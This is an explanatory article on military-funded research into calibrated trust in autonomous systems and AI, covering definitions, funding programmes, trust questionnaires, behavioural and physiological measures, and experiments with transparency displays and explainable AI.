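# Military research on calibrated trust in autonomous teammates, and its civilian uses

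## What is calibrated trust, and why do armed forces pay to study it?

Calibrated trust is trust in a machine that matches how well the machine performs. The term comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment. Operators who trust a machine too much will follow it into errors, and those who trust it too little will switch off something useful. Since about 2000, the United States armed forces have paid psychologists and engineers to study how people come to trust autopilots, drones, robots and artificial intelligence (AI), and how to keep that trust calibrated. Allied countries' armed forces have done the same on a smaller scale. Much of the research concerns human-machine teaming, in which people and machines share a task and adjust to each other.

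### The vocabulary

Much of this work takes its definitions from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. They define trust as an attitude, a person's sense that a machine (or another person) will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. Trustworthiness is how far the machine deserves that trust in a given task and setting. Reliance is the person's act of accepting the machine's output or leaving the task to it.

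How much people trust a machine often doesn't match how much they rely on it. Lee and See use a model from social psychology in which beliefs about the machine produce an attitude, such as trust, which produces an intention, which leads to action if circumstances allow. A pilot can trust an autopilot but not use it because there is no time to engage it, or because setting it up takes more effort than flying by hand. A record of who switched the machine on is therefore weak evidence of who trusted it.

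Military writers do not all use the word in this sense. *Trust and Influence* (Lyons, 2013), a briefing for the US Air Force's basic research office, takes its definition from management research, where trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of others who are hard to monitor. That is closer to an intention than to an attitude. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a policy study from Georgetown University, defines trust as confidence that a system can do its task and that its conclusions are reliable. This definition leaves out risk. People in two studies of "trust" may therefore have answered questions about different things.

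Lee and See show calibration on a graph, with the machine's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, where trust matches capability. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, and points below it represent undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust".

Calibration alone is not enough, because a person's trust can match a system's average reliability and still be wrong in every particular case. Suppose a program that identifies vehicles in photographs is right 95 percent of the time in clear weather and 65 percent of the time in fog, and that half the photographs show fog. An operator who gives every answer an 80 percent chance of being right matches the average exactly, but she will double-check too much in clear weather and too little in fog. She lacks resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences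 in reliability from case to case. Lee and See add specificity, which covers both whether a person's trust distinguishes between the parts and modes of a system and whether it changes from moment to moment as conditions do.

Parasuraman and Riley, of Catholic University and the manufacturer Honeywell, named the resulting behaviour in 1997. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which shows up as failures to monitor it and as skewed decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. They also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a job without regard for what is left for the human to do, and so cause misuse and disuse. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it flew them into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to notice that the navigation system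 had malfunctioned, and by Lee and See's account the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits.

A related term is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* applies this older vocabulary to AI agents with little change.

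Disuse commonly starts with false alarms, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of these to designers who forget how rare the danger is. A hypothetical detector catches 99 percent of threats and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless objects, and one object in a thousand is a threat. Out of 100,000 objects, it will flag 99 of the 100 threats and 999 of the 99,900 harmless objects, so only about one alarm in eleven is real. Among the nearly 99,000 objects it passes, only one is a threat. An operator with well-calibrated trust would therefore doubt the detector's alarms but rely on it when it raises none, and a single rating of "how much do you trust it?" can't capture that difference.

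### Why more trust is not better trust

Suppose a car's parking sensor almost always detects walls and other cars but often misses thin posts. After a year of parking beside walls, a driver has come to trust the sensor more and has stopped looking over her shoulder, so she is more likely to hit a post. Her neighbour's sensor beeps at heavy rain, so he has learned to ignore it and will sooner or later back into a wall. Advice to trust the sensor more would help him but harm her. Both would do best to rely on the sensor for walls and look for posts themselves.

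Lee and See's first advice to designers is to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." The most capable automation may also be the hardest to understand, and they suggest, while leaving the question open, that a simpler, less capable machine could sometimes serve better because its operator can tell when to rely on it.

People who are inclined to trust automation do not necessarily overtrust it. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that included a condition in which the machine's reliability stayed constant. In that condition, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 percent of the machine's failures, while the comparison group caught 18.7 percent. One explanation Lee and See offer, which they say needs testing, is that trusting people adjust more readily to what a machine can and cannot do.

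### Civilian origins

The idea of calibrated trust developed largely in research on industrial plants and aviation. Lee and See credit it to a 1987 paper by Muir and to later work by Lee and Moray. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, also traces it to Muir. Researchers in this tradition typically used a simulated pasteurisation plant. In the four experiments in Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, volunteers ran such a plant, chose between manual and automatic control, and rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own skill. Many of the accidents that made the research urgent happened in aviation. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, paid for Lee and See's review.

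The military was also interested early on. Lee and See take the concept of resolution from a 1998 paper that Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman gave at a symposium on command and control, the military's term for directing forces. The same few researchers were already writing for both military and civilian audiences.

Some of the founding experiments look less solid than the terms they introduced. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in a catalogue of replication attempts, records a failed 2021 replication of Muir and Moray's 1996 pasteuriser study, in which the new data did not follow the original patterns. The definition of calibrated trust is unaffected, since it describes only what good trust would be. But the failure affects what we know about how trust rises and falls, which designers need to understand.

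### One operator, several machines

A pasteuriser's operator watches one plant, but armed forces want one person to quickly direct several machines at once while an enemy is trying to deceive them.

Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, the final report on a grant from the Air Force's basic research office, sets out the reasoning. If operators' trust matches the reliability of their machines, they will supervise less, have attention free for other work and react sooner to surprises. Then fewer people may be able to manage more machines. His first experiment shows what the job looks like. Each of 161 students oversaw four simulated drones that flew to their targets unaided, while a recognition program labelled the vehicles there as enemy or friendly. The student could look at the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the label unseen. For some students one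 drone was right only 70 percent of the time and the other three were always right. Those who had no information about accuracy gave all four drones much the same trust, so that one bad machine pulled down the standing of three perfect ones. (Accuracy figures and feedback separated the ratings, but barely improved the decisions.)

A real operator needs time to check each label. Verifying every label saves no labour compared with giving each drone its own crew, and verifying none adds nothing to the machine's output. The human supervisor is therefore useful only when they know which outputs to check, and that depends on resolution at least as much as on the overall level of trust. Errors in either direction can kill in combat, because an operator may dismiss a correct warning and leave troops exposed to attack, or accept a wrong label and fire on friendly forces or civilians.

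Speed makes trust harder to calibrate. In *Trusting machine intelligence*, Mayer (2023) of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment expects AI to take over parts of military decision-making at a pace that may exceed what human planners can follow. He also describes a stacking effect, in which commanders who use AI to choose between plans depend on autonomous vehicles, which depend on AI that interprets sensor data. Misplaced trust in the sensor AI therefore affects every level above it, and he judges the possible consequences to be gravest at the commanders' level.

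Armed forces want soldiers to have more trust in machines, as well as better-calibrated trust, because soldiers who refuse to use a machine lose the protection it offers. Konaev and colleagues cite an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that a supply convoy in which unmanned trucks follow a crewed lead vehicle would put 37 percent fewer soldiers at risk than current practice. They also warn that an adversary can tamper with the data a system learns from or feed it images made to fool it, so trust that was justified in training may no longer be justified partway through a mission.

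The Air Force's 2010 study *Technology Horizons*, which Lyons quoted in his 2013 briefing, identified the lack of methods for establishing "certifiable trust in autonomous systems" as the greatest technological barrier to the advantages the Air Force hoped to gain from autonomy.

### Who has paid for the research

The clearest record of this research is from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). The chronology in *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) begins in 2009 with workshops on trust in cyberspace and on the weaknesses that misplaced trust creates. Measurement, culture and the predictors of trust followed in 2010. Autonomous machines became a focus in 2012, when a workshop of 40 experts from universities, industry and government led to a research initiative and several grants. A 2015 workshop covered teams of people and software agents. By 2021 eight parts of the laboratory had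 some form of trust research, including the munitions directorate, which was looking for ways to build trust in networked autonomous weapons.

The laboratory's basic research arm, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR), runs a portfolio called Trust and Influence, which in 2013 covered trust in machines, trust across cultures, and the effects of air strikes and messaging on people's attitudes. AFOSR's programme page, *Trust and Influence*, now emphasises how trust forms, lasts and recovers in teams of people and intelligent machines. The office's 2026 call, *Research Interests of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research*, still invites proposals for the portfolio. The Air Force has also bought applied research. Defense One's *Air Force explores trust issues among human-robot teams* reported a contract in 2016, due to run until 2023, to study the "trust calibration process"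 among pilots, intelligence analysts and maintenance crews.

Other funders and programmes, roughly in order of date:

- The Army Research Laboratory was publishing on the subject by 2001, when Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, took up the misuse and disuse of automated aids.
- The Office of Naval Research describes its programme, ONR's *Cognitive Science for Human Machine Teaming*, as a search for intelligent systems that can serve as teammates, trainers and assistants.
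- NATO's interest shows in a 2016 report from its Joint Air Power Competence Centre, which Mayer cites for the point that a fully autonomous system, unlike an automated one, is no longer completely predictable.
- DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, began Explainable AI (XAI) in 2017 to develop methods that give a person reasons for a learned model's output.
- Britain's Ministry of Defence published a concept note on human-machine teaming in 2018.
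- Australia's defence department has funded a research centre called Trusted Autonomous Systems since about the same time.
- DARPA launched Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) in 2019 to build systems that can assess and report their own competence.
- Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), also a DARPA programme of 2019, set out to build software that infers what human teammates know and intend.
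- Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which DARPA announced in the same year, used aerial dogfighting to study pilots' trust in combat automation.

In 2023 the Pentagon's research and engineering office and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute opened the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). Its work is part of test and evaluation, the formal process by which a military checks that a system works, alone and with its operators, before fielding it. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues report in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* that an Army laboratory has the task of developing standards for AI-enabled weapons. Carnegie Mellon acknowledged in its announcement of the centre, *SEI and DOD Center to Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, that there were still no established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI.

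## How is trust in a machine measured, and do the measures work?

Researchers can measure a person's trust in a machine by asking about it, watching what the person does with the machine's output, or recording signals from the body. Asking is the cheapest and most common method. Questionnaires and ratings pick up large differences in trust, such as the gap between a system that is usually right and one that is usually wrong. But no measure of the person alone can show whether the trust is calibrated, since that also depends on how good the machine is.

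### Questionnaires

The most popular questionnaire came out of Air Force research on information warfare. In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), Jian, Bisantz and colleagues objected that earlier researchers had based their questions on theory, some of it about trust between romantic partners. They wanted to build a scale from data instead, and published the result in a journal in 2000.

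The researchers started with a list of 138 words. Seven graduate students of linguistics and English judged which ones had to do with trust and suggested others, which left 96. Then 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust, some thinking about trust in general, some about trust between people and some about trust in automated systems. Finally, 30 people compared the 30 strongest words in all 435 possible pairs and rated how similar the words in each pair were. The researchers sorted the words into groups by similarity and wrote 12 statements to match the groups for automated systems.

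People rate each of the questionnaire's twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust, such as "the system is deceptive", and seven express trust, such as "I can trust the system". The researcher reverses the five distrust answers, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and adds up all twelve, giving a total from 12 to 84.

A single total makes sense only if distrust is the absence of trust. Jian and colleagues concluded that it is, because the words' trust ratings and distrust ratings correlated at −0.95 for automated systems. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.) But that figure describes what English words mean, and it doesn't show whether a person who has worked with a particular machine can be both impressed by it and wary of it. Nobody in the three studies rated a machine they had just used. In the last step, only ten of the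 30 people compared the words with automated systems in mind. Expert reviewers for George Mason University's database of human-robot interaction scales add that the researchers tested single words but published full statements, and did not report how they got from one to the other. The reviewers also say the researchers reported no test of validity, which would check whether the scale measures trust at all.

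Army researchers have since checked the scale on people who had worked with a machine. In *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) pooled 503 questionnaires from 91 people in six experiments with target-spotting software and self-driving vehicles. They used factor analysis to find questions whose answers rise and fall together, and these formed two groups, the distrust statements and the trust statements. With the distrust answers reversed, the two groups correlated at 0.56 across all the questionnaires, and at 0.69 when each person counted only once. A 2008 study of 60 people had come to the same conclusion. Trust and distrust are related, but much less closely than their opposite meanings suggest.

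Part of the split between the trust and distrust answers may come from the wording. People who tend to agree with whatever they read, or who overlook a negative, will answer the five negative statements alike whatever they think of the machine. Wright and colleagues offer some evidence that the difference is real. In all four trials of one experiment with 20 people, the trust answers followed how reliable participants thought the software was, while the distrust answers did so in only one trial. I don't think such a small sample settles the matter.

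People tend to rate the trust statements similarly. Ratings of "The system is dependable" and "The system is reliable" correlated at 0.90 in the pooled data, so the second statement adds little to the first. "I am familiar with the system" fits the others least well, which is unsurprising because people can be familiar with a bad machine.

*Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the survey's original form, which puts all five distrust statements before the seven trust statements, skews ratings towards trust. A researcher can still use it to compare two machines if the skew is about the same for both. But an average of 5 out of 7 doesn't show that people trust a machine fairly well, and judging calibration requires knowing how much they trust it. Researchers also often adapt the statements to their own experiments. *Systematic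 Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which studied this practice, warns that changing parts of a validated survey can easily undo the validation.

Kristin Schaefer of the Army Research Laboratory published a scale for human-robot interaction in 2016 that has people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will be, for example, dependable, predictable or responsive. Testers can compare those percentages with the robot's record, but the separate questions may add little. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) gave 12 of the scale's questions to 28 people after missions in a fighter simulator. Correlations between answers to the positive questions ranged from 0.41 to 0.98. A single underlying score accounted for 72 percent of the variation in those answers, so most people seem to have answered each question from the same overall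 opinion.

Defence testers wanted a shorter measure because they often have only a few minutes with a crew between trials. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, built the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) for them. Porter and Fealing (2022) explain in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* that before TOAST, testers inferred trust by watching whether people relied on a system. TOAST has nine questions, some about how well the person understands the system and the rest about how well it performs. The institute tried it on military-affiliated and civilian samples, and the answers fell into those two groups in both samples. The division is useful for calibration because an operator who rates a system's performance highly but admits to not understanding it may have no good reason for the high rating.

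Testers can now choose from more than 60 trust surveys, according to *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), a guide for the defence testing community. The surveys vary widely in quality. The guide recommends a scale with a single score to find out whether people trust a system, and one with several parts to find out why. It also recommends using short surveys during a task and longer ones between missions.

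### Accepting, checking and overriding

Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, infer trust from how an operator responds to a machine's recommendation. They treat accepting it unread as a sign of high trust, checking it first as a sign of moderately low trust, and rejecting it unread as a sign of very low trust. They leave out what the operator does after checking, because that decision depends on what the operator found.

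Like any record of reliance, these actions are weak evidence of trust, because they also depend on how busy the operator is. But behaviour has one great advantage over questionnaires, which is that a researcher can compare each action with whether the output was right. That takes two rates:

- Reliance when the machine is right: H = right outputs accepted ÷ all right outputs
- Reliance when the machine is wrong: F = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

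Ideally, H would be 1 and F would be 0. If p is the share of outputs that are right, the overall share accepted is pH + (1 − p)F. Many different pairs of H and F give the same overall share, so that share alone is a poor measure of how well someone is using the machine.

Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar, turns the two rates into a measure of sensitivity and a measure of bias:

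- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. Sensitivity is zero when a person accepts right and wrong outputs equally often, and grows as the person gets better at telling them apart. Bias is negative when a person leans towards accepting outputs and positive when they lean towards rejecting them.

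Suppose Ana and Ben each receive 100 labels from a program that identifies vehicles, and 80 of the labels are right. Both rate their trust at 5.5 out of 7, and both accept 80 labels.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Reported trust (1 to 7) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Labels accepted | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Right labels accepted | 76 of 80 (H = 0.95) | 64 of 80 (H = 0.80) |
| Wrong labels accepted | 4 of 20 (F = 0.20) | 16 of 20 (F = 0.80) |
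| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.49 | 0 |
| Bias (c) | −0.40 | −0.84 |

Neither a questionnaire nor a count of acceptances would show a difference between Ana and Ben. Both look perfectly calibrated, since each accepts 80 percent of the output of a program that is right 80 percent of the time. Yet Ben accepts four times as many wrong labels as Ana and rejects four times as many right ones. He would have done as well by accepting 80 percent of the labels at random, so he lacks what the previous section called resolution, which Ana has.

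The method needs many machine errors, so it takes longer to test whether an operator would catch a mistake when the machine makes few of them. Ana's F is based on 20 wrong labels, and 4 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 8 to 42 percent. If the program were wrong only once in 100 labels, a tester would need about 2,000 labels to see 20 errors.

### Heart rate, brain signals, gaze and speech

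Soldiers can't fill in a questionnaire during a fight, and their trust may change several times before they get the chance, so the Army has looked for signals of trust that sensors can record continuously. DARPA has looked for such signals in pilots' gaze in its air combat programme.

Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, put 28 cadets, in pairs, in charge of a simulated robotic gun vehicle, with one cadet driving and the other handling the weapon. The researchers collected questionnaires, gunnery scores, facial expressions, speech and wristband readings, and concluded that each kind of data gave different but complementary information about trust in the team. The differences could also mean that some of the measures had little to do with trust. An appendix documents heart-rate figures that the wristband had derived incorrectly from its own signal.

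A later Army study, *Potential Indicators of Team Trust* (Crowell, Forster and colleagues, 2023), examined about 300 variables from seven soldiers who spent two weeks operating one crewed combat vehicle and two robotic ones in a simulator. After each mission, the soldiers completed the 12-statement scale, a six-question rating of the machines from Muir and Moray's 1996 work, and a questionnaire about trust in their human teammates.

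The two questionnaires about trust in machines gave different results. Average heart rate correlated at 0.37 with the six-question rating, which would mean that hearts beat faster when soldiers trusted the machines more, but at −0.02 with the 12-statement scale. Breathing rate correlated with both, at 0.31 and 0.53. If a signal correlates with one measure of trust but not with another taken after the same missions, it isn't clear what the signal indicates. The findings on human teammates are no firmer. Crowell and colleagues describe lower heart rates among soldiers who trusted their teammates more, but the correlation they print for average heart rate is 0.04, indistinguishable from zero.

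They also compared 287 measures of heart, eye and brain activity with every question. Most of these came from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. After a strict correction for the number of comparisons, 6 of the 18 questions about machines showed a relationship with at least one measure. The correlations were large, between 0.57 and 0.71 in size:

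- Soldiers with stronger alpha waves at the back of the head said they were less wary of the system.
- Soldiers whose pupils varied more in size said they trusted it more and found it more dependable.
- The height at which soldiers fixed their gaze was related to how wary they were.

These figures deserve caution. The same seven people supplied all the data, and the correction doesn't allow for that. If one soldier happened to have unusually variable pupils and a trusting nature, the two would appear together mission after mission and look like a general pattern. Crowell and colleagues also link pupil variation to boredom and fatigue, which may set in when machines take over the work, so a bored operator and a trusting one could produce the same sensor reading. The researchers call the work exploratory and plan the studies these signals still need, in which they will deliberately raise and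 lower trust.

For speech, Crowell and colleagues used a sounder method, comparing each soldier only with himself or herself on other missions. Soldiers talked slightly more when they trusted their human teammates more (a correlation of 0.20). They also sounded slightly more negative (−0.20), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers suggest that people may feel freer to complain among colleagues they trust. Neither the amount of talk nor its tone was significantly related to trust in the machines.

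In Scielzo and Lin's study, the metal shell of the F-16 simulator interfered with the wristbands' wireless connection, and only the pilots' heart data survived. The paper reports that this data differed significantly between the moments around feedback on a decision and the rest of the mission. But the averages differ by 0.02 on a measure with a standard deviation of 0.28. That effect, about 0.07 standard deviations, is too small for a commander to learn anything from it about a particular pilot.

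### Ratings in real time

Researchers can also keep asking people about their trust during the task, as long as the question is short enough. Hartzler and colleagues, most of whom work for the military training company CAE, developed the Continuous Online Numerical Score, or CONS. Operators rate their trust from 1 to 5 and can move the rating up or down with a single key whenever their trust changes. A prompt flashes about every 30 seconds as a reminder.

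The researchers tried it on 28 people, 11 of them with military service, in a simulated rescue after a tornado in Houston. Each person flew four 12-minute missions, using four or eight drones to find survivors and bring them supplies. The system suggested flight paths, and every three minutes it switched between good paths and bad ones that might lead through smoke or off the map. Nobody told the participants that the quality would change.

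People were more likely to accept suggestions unread when their latest rating was high, as the researchers had hoped. The relationship was statistically significant but modest, and it rested on only 23 sets of suggestions accepted unread, less than one per person over all four missions. Participants checked 81 percent of the 841 sets. The statistical test also treated 749 responses from 28 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The average rating in the first three minutes was 2.98 when a mission opened with good suggestions and 2.66 when it opened with bad ones. Many participants ignored the prompts until a researcher reminded them aloud, which would be hard to do in combat.

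Scielzo and Lin then tested CONS in the F-16 simulator, where 14 military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience directed four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. The system gave a confidence score for whether each radar signal came from a real target or a decoy. Trust averaged 3.82 in missions where the scores were accurate, at least at the start, and 2.37 in missions where they were misleading, at least at the start. This large difference is the best evidence so far that the rating works. CONS also correlated at 0.59 with a shortened form of Schaefer's scale, so the two measures overlap but are not interchangeable.

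The design also gave some evidence about calibration. In one kind of mission the first three scores were wrong and the last two right, yet average trust over the whole mission was not statistically significantly higher than in missions where every score was wrong. People seem to have made up their minds early. Hartzler and colleagues had similarly found that participants whose mission began with bad suggestions later rejected more of the good ones.

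Neither study found a significant relationship between CONS and performance. This isn't necessarily a fault in the rating, because an operator with well-calibrated trust would do equally well trusting a good system or distrusting a bad one, so trust alone need not predict performance. The match between an operator's trust and the system's quality should predict it, but neither study calculated that match for individual operators.

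### Measuring the machine as well

The Army Research Laboratory has collected many of these measures in one software toolkit. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3) Software Development Documentation and User Guide* (Neubauer, Fitzhugh and colleagues, 2023) describes a first version with ten questionnaires and three ways of analysing a crew's communication: how much each member talks, who talks to whom, and what kinds of words they use. The laboratory planned to add bodily signals later. Automatic transcription made too many mistakes for a reliable analysis of what crews said.

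The toolkit plots each person's trust over time, with high trust in green, middling trust in yellow or orange, and low trust in red. This is a poor choice of colours because a crew's complete trust in a failing sensor will appear in green and its justified distrust in red. Neubauer and colleagues do want users to judge whether trust is too high, too low or well calibrated. But both parts of the toolkit measure only the crew, so users have to find data on the machine's performance elsewhere, perhaps in the laboratory's companion tools for tracking vehicles and missions.

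Razin and Alexander argue that testers must measure trust and trustworthiness separately. They break trustworthiness into two questions: whether the system can do what its designers, operators and commanders want when used correctly, and whether its intended operators can use it correctly. They also warn that vendors have an interest in maximising trust, which is a good reason for someone other than the vendor to measure it.

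In a laboratory, it is easy to tell when the machine is wrong, because the experimenter decides when it will fail. Shaw knew which of his drones was unreliable, and Hartzler and colleagues knew which flight paths were bad. In the field, a crew may learn the truth about a target days later or never. A crew that rejects a warning and moves on may not find out whether the threat was real, so the record will contain more information about the outputs crews accepted than about the ones they rejected.

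Most trust questionnaires are hard to compare with a machine's performance, even when that performance is well recorded. Suppose a crew scores 60 out of 84 on the 12-statement scale, and its detector is right 80 percent of the time. No formula converts one figure into the other. If training raises the score to 70, nobody can tell from the questionnaire whether the crew has become better calibrated or more gullible. The Pentagon opened its CaTE centre partly to address this problem.

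It would help to ask the operator how likely each output is to be right. Testers could then take all the outputs she rated at 90 percent and see whether about 90 percent of them were right. They could also see whether she gives lower figures to the outputs that turn out wrong, which would show her resolution. Giving probabilities takes more attention than a single keypress every 30 seconds, so it suits trials and training better than live missions. If testers also logged which outputs she accepted, checked and rejected, they could calculate H and F from the same session.

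Anyone measuring whether trust is well calibrated would have to repeat the measurement if the machine changed. Razin and Alexander point out that an AI system can get worse as conditions diverge from its training data, and can also improve as it learns more. An operator whose trust was well calibrated in the spring may trust the system too much by autumn, even if her level of trust hasn't changed.

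## Do explanations and transparency displays make trust better calibrated?

Explanations and transparency displays can make trust better calibrated, but less reliably than their designers hoped. In Army experiments, operators usually made better decisions when a display showed a machine's reasons. But in one of those experiments, additional information made operators more willing to accept bad advice. In studies of explainable AI, people who got reasons with a machine's advice were only slightly more accurate than people who got the advice alone.

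Suppose a navigation app suggests a detour and explains that there is heavy traffic ahead. The explanation may lead the driver to like the app more, trust it more and better understand how it picks a route. But she will choose better roads only if the explanation helps her tell good detours from bad ones, for instance because she can see that the road ahead is clear. Researchers have measured all four effects (liking, trust, understanding and performance), and a gain in one does not guarantee a gain in another. Performance comes closest to showing calibration, especially when researchers record people's responses separately for cases where the machine is right and cases where it is wrong.

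### The Army's transparency model

Transparency, in this research, means information on an operator's screen about a machine's goals, reasoning and expected results. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory proposed a model of what such a screen should contain, the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. An agent here is software that assesses a situation and proposes or takes actions. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on. In the psychologist Mica Endsley's theory, it consists of noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and anticipating what will happen next. The SAT model has a level of information to support each of these:

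- Level 1 shows what the agent is doing, including its goal and its current plan.
- Level 2 shows why, including the facts and constraints the agent took into account.
- Level 3 shows what the agent expects to happen and how uncertain it is.

An agent might recommend sending drone B to search a harbour. At Level 1, the operator sees drone B's route. Level 2 adds that drone A is closer but low on fuel, and Level 3 adds that drone B should arrive in six minutes and that fog may block its camera. If the operator knows that the ground crew has just refuelled drone A, she can see from Level 2 that the recommendation depends on old information. If she saw only the route, she would have little reason to doubt it.

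*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, traces the model partly to Lee and See's account of trust, in which people judge a machine by its purpose, how it works and how well it performs. The review also describes Lyons's broader 2013 scheme, in which the machine reports on the operator as well, for example by warning that he seems tired. One of Lyons's examples shows how reasons could improve calibration. An operator who knows that a robot combines satellite images with readings from ground sensors will know to doubt the robot if an enemy compromises the sensors.

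### Experiments with unmanned vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model on people directing a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan as best and another as second best. Everyone completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. At every level, the agent was wrong in three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

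Performance, trust and participants' ratings of the system's usability all rose with transparency, while workload and response time did not increase. Mercado and colleagues contrast this with previous research, in which transparency improved performance and calibration but operators needed more time and effort.

The increase in trust is an improvement only if people had trusted the agent too little before, because the agent was right in five of eight missions at every transparency level. The increase in performance is stronger evidence of better calibration. Someone who always accepted the top recommendation would have been right in 62.5 percent of missions at every level, so the display must have changed which plans people chose. They may have accepted more of the good plans, rejected more of the bad ones, or both.

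The display was also well suited to the kind of mistake the agent made. When an agent goes wrong because it lacks information, an operator who has that information and can see the agent's reasons has a good chance of noticing. A display of reasons would be less useful against a faulty sensor, because the agent would give sensible reasons based on a false reading and the operator would have nothing to check that reading against.

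*Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), by Stowers and colleagues, reports another test of an interface built on the SAT model. People seemed to consider the interface less usable when it showed the agent's uncertainty, but they performed better and relied more on key parts of it. A designer who went by the usability ratings might have removed information that was helping users.

*Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) makes the Army's most favourable claim about calibration. It covers two interfaces, one for infantry working with a ground robot and one for managing a group of robotic vehicles. In user tests, greater transparency went with better team performance and more appropriate trust. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) report in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that trust did not rise further when the display included uncertainty.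 Operators may have taken the uncertainty information seriously or ignored it, and the trust ratings alone cannot show which.

### When more information made things worse

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) measured complacency by how often people accepted an agent's wrong recommendations. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching for targets. When there was a possible hazard ahead, the agent, RoboLeader, could suggest another route. Different groups saw different amounts of its reasoning.

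In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but not about the alternative. Those who could see RoboLeader's reasons were less complacent. But when the display added information that left the situation ambiguous, participants became complacent again, performed worse and had less well-calibrated trust. A plausible explanation is that people who can't tell whether a detail counts for or against a recommendation, and who have other work to do, find it easiest to accept the recommendation.

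In the second experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route. Access to the agent's reasoning now made little difference to complacency, and individual differences seemed to matter more. This may be because an operator who can see that the alternative route is dangerous doesn't need to infer it from the agent's explanation. Wright and colleagues conclude that giving operators more information about the task may offset some of the harm done by poorly matched explanations.

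This suggests a different design priority from the one the SAT model implies. Showing the operator the situation itself may be more useful than showing more of the agent's reasoning about it. The two compete for screen space and the operator's attention.

Bhaskara found five studies that had varied the level of transparency, including the work by Mercado, Stowers and Wright and their colleagues. Information about an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but in some experiments additional information made it worse. Transparency did not seem to affect response time or workload. The results for uncertainty conflicted:

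- Mercado and colleagues found that trust rose only when the display included uncertainty. Selkowitz and colleagues found that trust rose when it included reasoning, but that adding uncertainty had no such effect.
- Usability ratings rose in Mercado's study when the display showed both reasoning and uncertainty, but fell in Stowers's study when it showed uncertainty.
- Only Selkowitz and colleagues measured situation awareness. It improved when the display showed reasoning and predicted outcomes, but not when it showed uncertainty as well.

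The findings on uncertainty may conflict because the displays presented it differently. An operator can check a warning such as "fog may block the camera," but with "confidence 70 percent" she has to rely on the machine's estimate of its own reliability. The five studies are also not fully independent, since Chen, who proposed the model, co-wrote at least four of them. They support showing an operator the reasons for a recommendation, but they give designers little guidance on how much else to show.

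### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

A programmer who writes an agent's rules knows the reasons for its actions and can display them on a screen. A neural network instead learns from data by adjusting large sets of numbers that an operator can't interpret. DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, looked for ways to extract reasons from such systems or to build systems whose reasons people could read.

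In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha define an explainable system as one that can explain its rationale, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave. Gunning managed the programme and Aha led its evaluation. They had in mind two kinds of user, an intelligence analyst who must decide which of an algorithm's alerts to pursue and an operator who must decide which missions an autonomous vehicle can handle. Both need resolution, meaning trust that varies with how reliable the system is in each case, because knowing only its average reliability helps them little.

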